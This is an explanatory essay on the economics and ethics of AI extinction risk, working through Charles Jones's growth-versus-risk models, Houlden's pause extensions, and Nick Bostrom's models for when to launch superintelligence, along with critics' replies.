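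The concerned participants in the forecasting project feared a catastrophe more than the sceptics did, but they also saw a better chance of a wonderful future. Their median estimate was a 38% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would be in wide use and people in a typical country would rate their lives above 8 out of 10, compared with less than 6 in the early 2020s. The sceptics gave this only 13.5%. They thought it more likely that life would stay roughly as good as it is now, or that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely. The survey asked participants how likely each outcome was, but not whether the chance of a wonderful future was worth the risk of a catastrophe.

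## Faster growth with a risk of extinction: Charles Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; a later version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones models how long people should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his example, the AI makes living standards grow by 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, but each year of running it brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones works out the answer for several sets of preferences. One set favours running the AI for 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction over that time. Another, also standard in economics, favours stopping after four and a half years.

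In each case an imaginary planner decides for everyone and tries to maximise total welfare, as Ingrid would. So even utilitarians who share a forecast can disagree about this gamble, because they differ over how much welfare extra wealth brings.

### What another dollar is worth

Most people would get more out of an extra $1,000 if they were poor than if they were rich. Economists use a number called curvature, or risk aversion, to describe how quickly this benefit shrinks as people get richer. Jones writes it as γ (gamma). If someone's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them as before when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

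In Jones's model, a person who consumes an amount c in a year has this much welfare that year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

When γ is exactly 1, the formula is ū + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive.

To set ū, Jones starts from a common American estimate that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. If today's average consumption is set to 1, the formula becomes 6 + ln c for a γ of 1, and 7 − 1/c for a γ of 2. The table shows the results for people who get much richer.

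| γ | Welfare today | With 10 times the consumption | With 55 times the consumption | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 | 10.0 | None |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.98 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 6.4998 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, no amount of wealth can make a year of life more than one-sixth better than it is for the average American today. If γ is 1, welfare rises slowly with wealth but has no upper limit.

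### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, the planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and the chance of extinction is δ a year. After T years, consumption has risen by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and danger arrive at once. If humanity survives, consumption stays at its new level from then on.

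The planner tries to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the welfare of the survivors:

e^(−δT) × u(c)

Suppose the AI has run for some time and the planner is considering one more year. The expected cost is the chance of extinction times the welfare people would lose, δ × u(c). The benefit is that consumption rises by a fraction g. An extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c), the slope of the welfare curve, so the benefit is g × c × u′(c). It makes sense to continue as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. Dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) shows that the planner should stop at the level of consumption c* where

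v(c*) = g/δ, with v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is 6 for the average American today and rises as people get richer, because each dollar matters less to them. The ratio g/δ is the growth that people get for each unit of risk, which is 10%/1% = 10. The planner therefore runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

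When γ is 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption has risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

With a γ of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, which means consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4%. With a γ of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when consumption is up by 27% and the total risk is about 2%.

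Neither the size of the population nor the weight the planner gives to the future affects the stopping rule, because each multiplies the loss from extinction and the gain from growth equally. Each future person loses a life if the AI kills everyone and is richer if it doesn't. So in this model, a planner who counts only people now alive stops at the same time as one who counts every later generation.

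A person's own wealth does make a difference. Suppose three people all have a γ of 2 and accept the same forecast. The first has the average American's consumption and values a year of life at 6 years' consumption. The second has half as much consumption and values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, while the third has twice as much and values it at 13. At a yearly risk of 1%, the third person would refuse to start the AI. At a yearly risk of 2%, where g/δ is 5, only the second would start it. The three agree on facts and values but reach different verdicts because they have different amounts to gain. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones points out that poor countries may for this reason be more willing than rich ones to take risks with AI.

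### How much the facts matter

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls from 10 to 5. A year of life is already worth 6 to the average American, so the planner should never start the AI, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. At a 1% risk, a planner with a γ of 1 would run the AI for 40 years. Jones writes that both risk figures are made up, and that the range of uncertainty surely includes both.

In this model, γ has no effect on whether planners start the AI, because they all begin with a v of 6. They all start it if the yearly risk is below about 1.67% and refuse if it is higher. They disagree only about when to stop. At a yearly risk of 0.01%, even a planner with a γ of 2 would run the AI for about 50 years, so people with quite different values could support the same policy for decades.

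A small change in the facts can also have the same effect as a change in values. If a planner with a γ of 1 thinks the yearly risk is 1.6%, the formula gives two and a half years of AI and a total risk of about 4%. A planner with a γ of 2 who thinks the yearly risk is 1% accepts the same total risk. Someone who knew only the total risk each planner accepted could not tell whether they differed over values or over the forecast.

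Actual disagreement about the facts is much wider than this. In the forecasting project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, one group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than a hundred times the other's.

The benefit is uncertain too. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will be delayed because growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. The dangers could come sooner, since someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack a bank or a virology lab. In the first model, this delay would lower g in the early years without lowering δ, so people should be more reluctant to start.

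### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, people either adopt the AI for good or never use it, and the risk of extinction comes only once, on the day they adopt it. If they don't adopt it, consumption still grows by 2% a year. Each year 1% of people die, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

Jones calculates a risk cut-off, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given set of values still favours going ahead. To find it, he adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each future year, giving less weight to later years, and does this once with AI and once without. The cut-off δ* is the probability that makes the two options equally good:

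(1 − δ*) × (total welfare with AI) = total welfare without AI

The table gives the cut-offs for an AI that raises growth to 10% and for one that immediately delivers infinite consumption, which Jones calls a singularity. In the last two columns, the AI also halves the death rate, so life expectancy doubles to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
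|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more extinction risk than 10% growth does. With a γ of 2, wealth can raise welfare from 6 to at most 7. If welfare would otherwise stay at 6 forever, reaching 7 would be worth at most a one in seven chance of extinction. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring most of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

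If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite welfare, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) get a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a separate model in which the risk of extinction rises gradually as consumption grows. When curvature is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk, no matter how much AI speeds up growth. When curvature is 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more risk, and the amount depends much more on how fast the economy grows.

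In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) gave cut-offs for 10% growth of 33%, 2% and 0.5% for a γ of 1, 2 and 3, somewhat lower than those in the 2023 paper. As in the paper, the largest drop is between a γ of 1 and 2.

### Lives against lives

Halving mortality raises the cut-off at 10% growth from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. Jones explains this by saying that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". An AI that cures cancer and might kill everyone removes one cause of death and adds another, and Jones said in the talk, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." Extra wealth quickly stops adding much to a life, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from any discount for coming later.

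The planner would accept a risk of extinction of up to about 25% for AI that halves the death rate, even if it made nobody richer. In the baseline case, the planner gives each year 1% less weight than the year before, and 1% of people die each year. A steady stream of welfare is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of it. If AI halves the death rate, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The planner accepts the risk as long as the chance of survival is at least 50/67, or about 75%.

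The calculation gives the same numbers for someone with a person-affecting view, if we leave out all future births and suppose that people discount their own later years by 1% a year. Someone who doesn't discount later years would compare 100 more years of life with 200, and accept a risk of up to 50%. Nick Bostrom later built his own model around the life expectancy of people now alive.

### Why caring more about the future can favour the gamble

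If the AI only makes people richer, people in Jones's model who care more about future generations accept less risk of extinction. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the cut-off for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a γ of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a γ of 3. If the planner gives later years almost as much weight as the present, the cut-off falls towards zero, because an enormous future is at stake and wealth can improve it by only a limited amount.

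But if the AI also halves mortality, the cut-offs rise from about 30% and 27% to 91% for both values of γ. The planner's total shrinks each year at the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate, which in this version is 0.55% without AI and only 0.05% with it. A steady stream of welfare is therefore worth 1/0.0055, or about 182 years, without AI, and 1/0.0005, or 2,000 years, with it. Since the future with AI is eleven times as valuable as the safe one, the planner will accept a one in eleven chance of surviving to reach it, which is a 91% risk of extinction.

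Much of that extra value comes from additional people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. He shows that people can be willing to take large risks even without this faster growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population ends up twice as large, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future will accept a 50% risk of extinction. The acceptable risk rises from 50% to 91% only if the population keeps growing faster and the planner counts the welfare of all the extra people.

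Someone can care deeply about the future and reject that last step. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, considers planners for whom extra people add less and less welfare as the population grows. It also assumes that AI can raise the birth rate, since an AI that could double lifespans might well do that too. If AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, a planner who gives every extra person full weight accepts a 52% risk of extinction. One who applies a γ of 1 to population but a higher γ to consumption accepts 36%, and a more cautious version accepts 8%. So whether caring about the future is a reason to take the gamble depends on how much it matters to have more people, which utilitarians and others have long disagreed about.

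### Is γ a value or a fact?

Economists usually treat γ as something they can measure. They can observe how people choose between a safe income and a risky one, and infer how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's income rises. If γ is a fact of this kind, a disagreement over whether it is 1 or 2 is empirical, and better data could settle it.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. With that value, the optimal choice in Jones's first model is to run the AI for about eight years, which raises consumption by a factor of 2.25 at a total extinction risk of 8%. In his second model, the highest acceptable extinction risk is about 10% for an AI that brings 10% growth but doesn't lengthen people's lives.

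But such measurements come from the range of incomes that people have now, and the planner has to apply them to a world 55 times as rich. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, mentions an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that a person with unlimited money can live better today than such a person could a thousand years ago, because medicines and machines now exist that nobody could buy then. If new products keep raising the ceiling on welfare, growth is worth more than the formula for a γ of 2 implies. This is still a question of fact, though no experiment can answer it today.

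Even a perfect measurement would leave some evaluative questions open. People differ in how much risk they like to take, so someone has to decide whose γ counts. Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. It is also an evaluative premise that the choices people make about their own money should determine how much risk to take with everyone's survival. A man who bets half his savings on a start-up has not agreed to bet the human race on the same terms. (A planner's γ can express an objection to inequality as well, since it determines how much more a dollar counts when it goes to a poor person.)

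Jones's own reaction could support either reading. When he found that a γ of 1 meant accepting a one in three chance of killing everyone, he concluded, "I'm not log utility at all" (log utility is the formula with a γ of 1). Perhaps he imagined the choice and found that his preferences didn't fit the formula. Or perhaps he was sure that the gamble would be wrong and rejected the formula because it implied otherwise. He had thought he would accept a risk of perhaps half a percent, but after seeing the result for longer lives, he wondered whether his preferences supported 25%.

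The test for fundamental disagreement helps a little in telling whether a dispute over γ is about facts or values. Suppose two people who disagree about γ accept the same complete study of how much happier people become as they get richer and what gambles people take with their own money. If the two then agree on γ, their disagreement was about facts. If one still says that a planner should be more cautious with humanity than people are with their savings, they probably disagree about values, even though economists would record the difference as two different numbers for γ.

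Jones's models also rest on a value judgment that is separate from γ. They treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and that their view could lead to lower cut-offs. Someone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad could accept all of Jones's inputs, including γ, and still reject his cut-offs as too high.

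### Waiting for a safer AI

In Jones's first model, the economy grows only while the AI is running. Houlden instead lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI, and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. AI then raises growth to 10% from 2% rather than from zero. For a planner with a γ just above 1, at a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. More cautious planners no longer run the AI at all. If AI brings 30% growth, the 2% makes less difference.

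Houlden also lets the planner pause before starting the AI, to give safety research time to reduce the danger. In one example, AI brings 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. But the pause also delays the growth, and the planner gives less weight to later years. Houlden finds that the pause raises total welfare by as much as 3.27%, but only when γ is low and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the other cases, welfare falls slightly.

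Houlden then let the planner choose how long to pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original 2024 results suggested that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell fast and the planner had either a low γ or a low discount rate. The best pause lasted 5 years in one case, cutting the yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, cutting it to 0.27%.

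In August 2025, Houlden corrected these last results. The original code had settled on pause lengths that were better than similar ones, without checking whether a very different length would be better still. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases where the original table showed no pause, so the model supports waiting more than the first version suggested. It still assumes that waiting makes AI safer, and Houlden warns that a pause would do this only if it came with investment in safety research.

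### Paying to reduce the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that people will develop it anyway. He compares the danger with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and to which the United States responded by giving up about 4% of a year's GDP, the total output of its economy. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person.

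This calculation doesn't include any value for future generations. People with person-affecting views and people with impersonal views can therefore both support spending more to reduce the risk, although those with impersonal views will usually want to spend more. In Jones's main example, the risk over the next ten years is 1%, and unlimited spending could remove half of it. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year if only people now alive count, and 29.5% if the planner also counts one future generation of the same size.

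Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, how much of it people can remove, how effective the spending is and how much a life is worth. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In about a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

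The largest of these figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's simpler calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, using his figure of $85,000 for GDP per person. In his example, that spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person.

Jones has also made a more modest proposal that is easier to defend. In the San Francisco talk, he said that spending $100 billion a year to reduce the risk would be easy to justify on selfish grounds, and guessed that AI companies and others were spending perhaps $1 billion. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years would come to about $3,000 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that would be worth paying if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%.

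## Longer lives for people now alive: Nick Bostrom's timing argument

Jones's planner accepted far more risk for an AI that halves the death rate than for one that only makes people richer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this idea much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people should launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to give those now alive the longest and best lives. Under many of his assumptions, people should launch it within a few years, even if it might well kill everyone.

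About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will soon die without it. He rejects the common comparison between developing AI and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play can expect to go on living as before, while nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine changes radically.

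Bostrom takes a person-affecting view here and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In a 2003 paper, he argued that on an impersonal view safety matters far more than speed. In both papers, he believed that technology might greatly lengthen life and might also destroy humanity, so comparing them shows how much the verdict depends on whose welfare counts.

### The go/no-go model

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

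(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The general version uses the yearly death rate before and after a successful launch (m0 and m1) and the quality of life before and after (q0 and q1). Launching raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The table shows the resulting risk cut-offs.

| Remaining life expectancy after launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
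|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, the AI cures some diseases but doesn't stop ageing, so people gain only 20 years. Even then, someone who cares only about life expectancy should accept a one in three chance of dying immediately.

These cut-offs apply to the chance that everyone dies. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable chance of building such a system could be higher still. But the model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader worried that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a life lasted 1,400 years and were as bad as life today is good, each percentage point of its probability would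 count against launching as much as two percentage points of extinction risk.

### Waiting for safer AI

In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would raise the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, but about 2.5% of people would die in the meantime. Since 82% of 97.5% is about 80%, waiting a full year gains almost nothing, and the best wait is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, which far outweighs the deaths during that year, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

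The formula for the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

Here p0 is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. If research removes a fraction g of the risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). People should therefore launch as soon as the risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). When research removes 10% of the risk each year, this threshold is about 19%, whatever the starting risk.

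Very fast and very slow progress both favour a short wait. With a starting risk of 50%, people should launch at once if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves too little. They should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90%, because research then finishes most of the job quickly. The waits are longest when the danger is extreme and progress is slow. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives 31 years. (The table in the paper has 14.3 years for this case, a slip that a reader found in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.)

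### How values change the cut-off and the wait

So far, every year of life has counted the same, whether it comes next year or in the year 3000. Bostrom then adds three assumptions: people care less about later years, life after the launch is better, and each extra year adds less value to a life that is already long. The table adds them one at a time. The cut-offs are for a choice between launching now and never launching, and those below the first row follow from his formulas. The waits assume that the risk falls by 10% a year.

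| Assumption added | Cut-off | Wait if risk is 20% | Wait if risk is 50% | Wait if risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years add less and less value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

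Discounting lowers the cut-off so much because it makes the later centuries nearly worthless. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so a successful launch less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life. Two people who both want to live as long as possible could therefore differ by more than 50 percentage points on the highest risk worth taking, only because one cares less about the distant future.

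If life after the launch is much better than life today, a higher discount rate can shorten the best wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays as good as now, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate should still wait while the risk is above 34%, because waiting improves their chance of reaching that life.

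The last assumption is based on the fact that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Bostrom uses the same kind of curvature as Jones, but applies it to years of life instead of money. He sets it at 0.26, based on studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. With this curvature, 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. As with Jones's γ, the number comes from people in ordinary circumstances, and nobody has measured how much people value additional years after living for centuries.

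The waits in the table vary much less than the cut-offs, because steady research soon makes the AI safe enough under any of these assumptions. Values matter more when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the waits for the four rows are zero, 29 years, zero and 4.4 years.

### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and then to slow down after researchers have solved the easier problems. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, the first 3.6 months with AGI remove about 30% of the remaining risk, and the first 16 months remove almost half of it.

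In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. If the risk is 20% today, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months once AGI exists and then deploy it widely. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk is 50% today and three years if it is 80%.

Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could make AGI arrive sooner. In the 20% case, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This brings the launch forward by four years and, by his figures, raises the risk at launch from about 8% to about 10%. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The calculation assumes that researchers would learn as quickly from an AGI built in a rush as from one built after five more years of safety work. This may be too optimistic, because some of the methods for testing the AGI might be developed during those five years.

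In a more elaborate model, people don't know how dangerous their AI is and run tests while they wait. A system with a 30% risk, for example, has a 30% chance of failing each test. The best plan is then to launch early if the AI keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance.

All these waits would be longer if other medical advances reduced the death rate first. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI at a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait carries now. He does not estimate how likely such an advance is, and one reader considered this a glaring omission in a paper that models safety progress in so much detail. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer,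 but said it had been slow so far.

He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could drive development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He considers it less risky for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. These are all predictions, so someone who shares his values could still support a treaty if they expected it to work better than he does.

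### Old and young

The average person has 40 years left, but the best wait is different for people with more or less time. Suppose one person has ten years left and another has sixty, and both accept that the risk is 50% now and falls by 10% a year. Neither discounts later years, and each wants only to live as long as possible. Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about four months for the older person and almost 13 years for the younger one. Like Jones's rich and poor planners, they agree on the facts and the goal but have different amounts to lose.

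Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and many of them won't live long enough to see the odds improve. He therefore thinks prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, should want an earlier launch than utilitarians who also count only people now alive.

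This conclusion depends partly on how age affects who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers four views.

| Who is worse off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best wait |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | The old | Shorter |
| People who have had fewer years so far | The young | Longer |
| People whose whole lives will be shorter | In rich countries, mostly the old | Shorter in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
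| People who won't reach about 70 | The young | Much longer |

Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease and will die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. Bostrom finds it implausible that the younger one has a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years. Their claims seem equal, which fits the third view, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger, which fits the first.

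The third view is harder to apply, because it depends on how long people of each age will live in total. Today's children in rich countries can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, while people over 100 have already lived longer than most children will. Bostrom suggests that people now around 80 will have the shortest lives. Since far more people are well below 80 than well above it, giving more weight to shorter lives mostly favours the old. The effect is uncertain in poor countries, because many infants die there.

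He calls the fourth view the "full cup". It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living much longer adds little. On this view, a successful launch is worth less because most of the extra centuries hardly count, although a better life would still matter. A failed launch would take from the young years they would otherwise have had, while the old would lose little. Someone with this view should therefore wait much longer before launching.

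Bostrom replies that people find the full cup plausible because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and a loss of independence. If medicine restored youthful health, he sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at 70. He also cites a 1998 study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, and it counts strongly against the full cup. But someone can accept that an extra year would be good for an 80-year-old and still think that a child has a stronger claim to it.

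Bostrom decides who is worse off by looking at the lives people would have without AGI. A prioritarian about length of life could look instead at the lives people end up with. If the launch kills everyone, the worst off are then the children, who will have lived for only a few years. Suppose a 10-year-old would otherwise live to 80. If every year counts equally, the go/no-go cut-off for this child is 95%. If we take the square root of the child's total years, which gives more weight to short lives, the cut-off falls to 83%. It is still very high because 1,400 years is so long, but the drop shows that concern for the worse off can also be a reason for caution.

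### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

In a footnote, Bostrom says his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. In response to the paper, one critic drew from this a conclusion that most people would find monstrous. If a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth taking, it should be just as good to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years.

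The critic then argued that the gamble is the worse option for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because its failure would leave nobody alive. If 3% of people survived, those roughly 240 million people could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be misleading. His later models add considerations that the first one leaves out. He also said that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. He added that a lottery that gives everyone the same chance still leaves some people with centuries of life and others with none, which egalitarians may find bad in itself.

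Bostrom's first reply limits what the 97% means but, as the critic pointed out, doesn't remove the difficulty. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in his first timing model is when the risk is 32%, and killing a third of humanity to extend the lives of the rest is still monstrous.

A government that declines to ban AI can say that it only allowed technology to progress and didn't kill anyone. The company that launches the AI can't say this so easily, because it would be taking the action that might kill everyone.

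The point about equality separates the two cases, at least for someone like Paul. In the gamble, either everyone gets a very long life or everyone dies, so it doesn't create the gap between people that he objects to. If Ingrid counts only people now alive, she has no such reason to prefer the gamble. She would have to accept both options or look for something besides total welfare to explain why one is wrong.

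### The same choice on an impersonal view

A very different answer follows if the welfare of future generations counts too. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagines that people eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10 trillion stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, this would make 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would therefore cost more than 10 trillion lives that people could have lived. If computers could run human minds, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second. (Dividing his figure for a century by the number of seconds gives about 3 × 10²⁸, so he has rounded up.)

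Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed, even though this seems to be a strong argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades, so any change in the chance that settlement happens at all matters far more. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity's future lasts at least a billion years, a 10-million-year delay loses at most 1% of it, while an extra percentage point of existential risk loses 1% of it in expectation.

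Suppose again that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that two people agree on this forecast. If one counts only people now alive, and doesn't discount later years, they should launch after eight months, when the risk is still about 19%. If the other counts a billion years of future lives, they should wait until another year of research would lower the risk by less than one in a billion. That would take about 160 years, by which time nearly everyone now alive would be dead.

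The 160 years depend on the absence of any other threat to humanity during the wait. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carried a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, and a successful launch removed them, the best wait would fall to about 29 years. So people with an impersonal view also have to weigh one danger against another, but ordinary deaths from old age hardly affect their answer. (They also have to decide whether extinction would really empty the future, since some people think that AI systems could replace humans without any loss of value.)

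The 2003 paper already contained the idea behind the 2026 one. Bostrom wrote that the conclusion about safety is weaker for a utilitarian who cares only about existing people. If none of them will live long enough to benefit from settling other stars, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He called this a very important concern but not one that outweighs everything else. If some of them might live that long, such a utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone. The 2026 paper quantifies this tradeoff, so Bostrom could have written it without changing his mind about extinction.

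### Caring about children and about humanity

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting only people now alive is different from counting only how long and how well they live. Ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, he wrote, and they want the world not to end. Some also want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could give weight to these wishes, because people now alive hold them.

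In the paper's section on caring for others, Bostrom grants that a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. But her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. This is a reasonable answer about relatives who are already alive. It doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue, because nobody has an equal and opposite wish for it to end soon. In reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said that this wish would need an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, which he had left for possible future work.

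Even a small concern for future generations changes the result a great deal. One reader reran the first timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19% by Bostrom's formula. The best wait was at least four years in every case the reader tested.

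How much people care about this is an empirical question, and commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about it. One noted that birth rates are falling worldwide, that politicians mostly argue about the living, and that Schubert and his colleagues found that most people do not consider extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and store nuclear waste for centuries. He was also confident that nearly all politicians, if asked, would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died.

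The infertility case is a good test because it removes future generations without shortening anyone's life. One version of Schubert's survey used a similar case, in which the catastrophe sterilised people, and the answers suggest that many people do care whether humanity continues. But the survey had no question about how many years of their own lives they would give up for humanity to continue.

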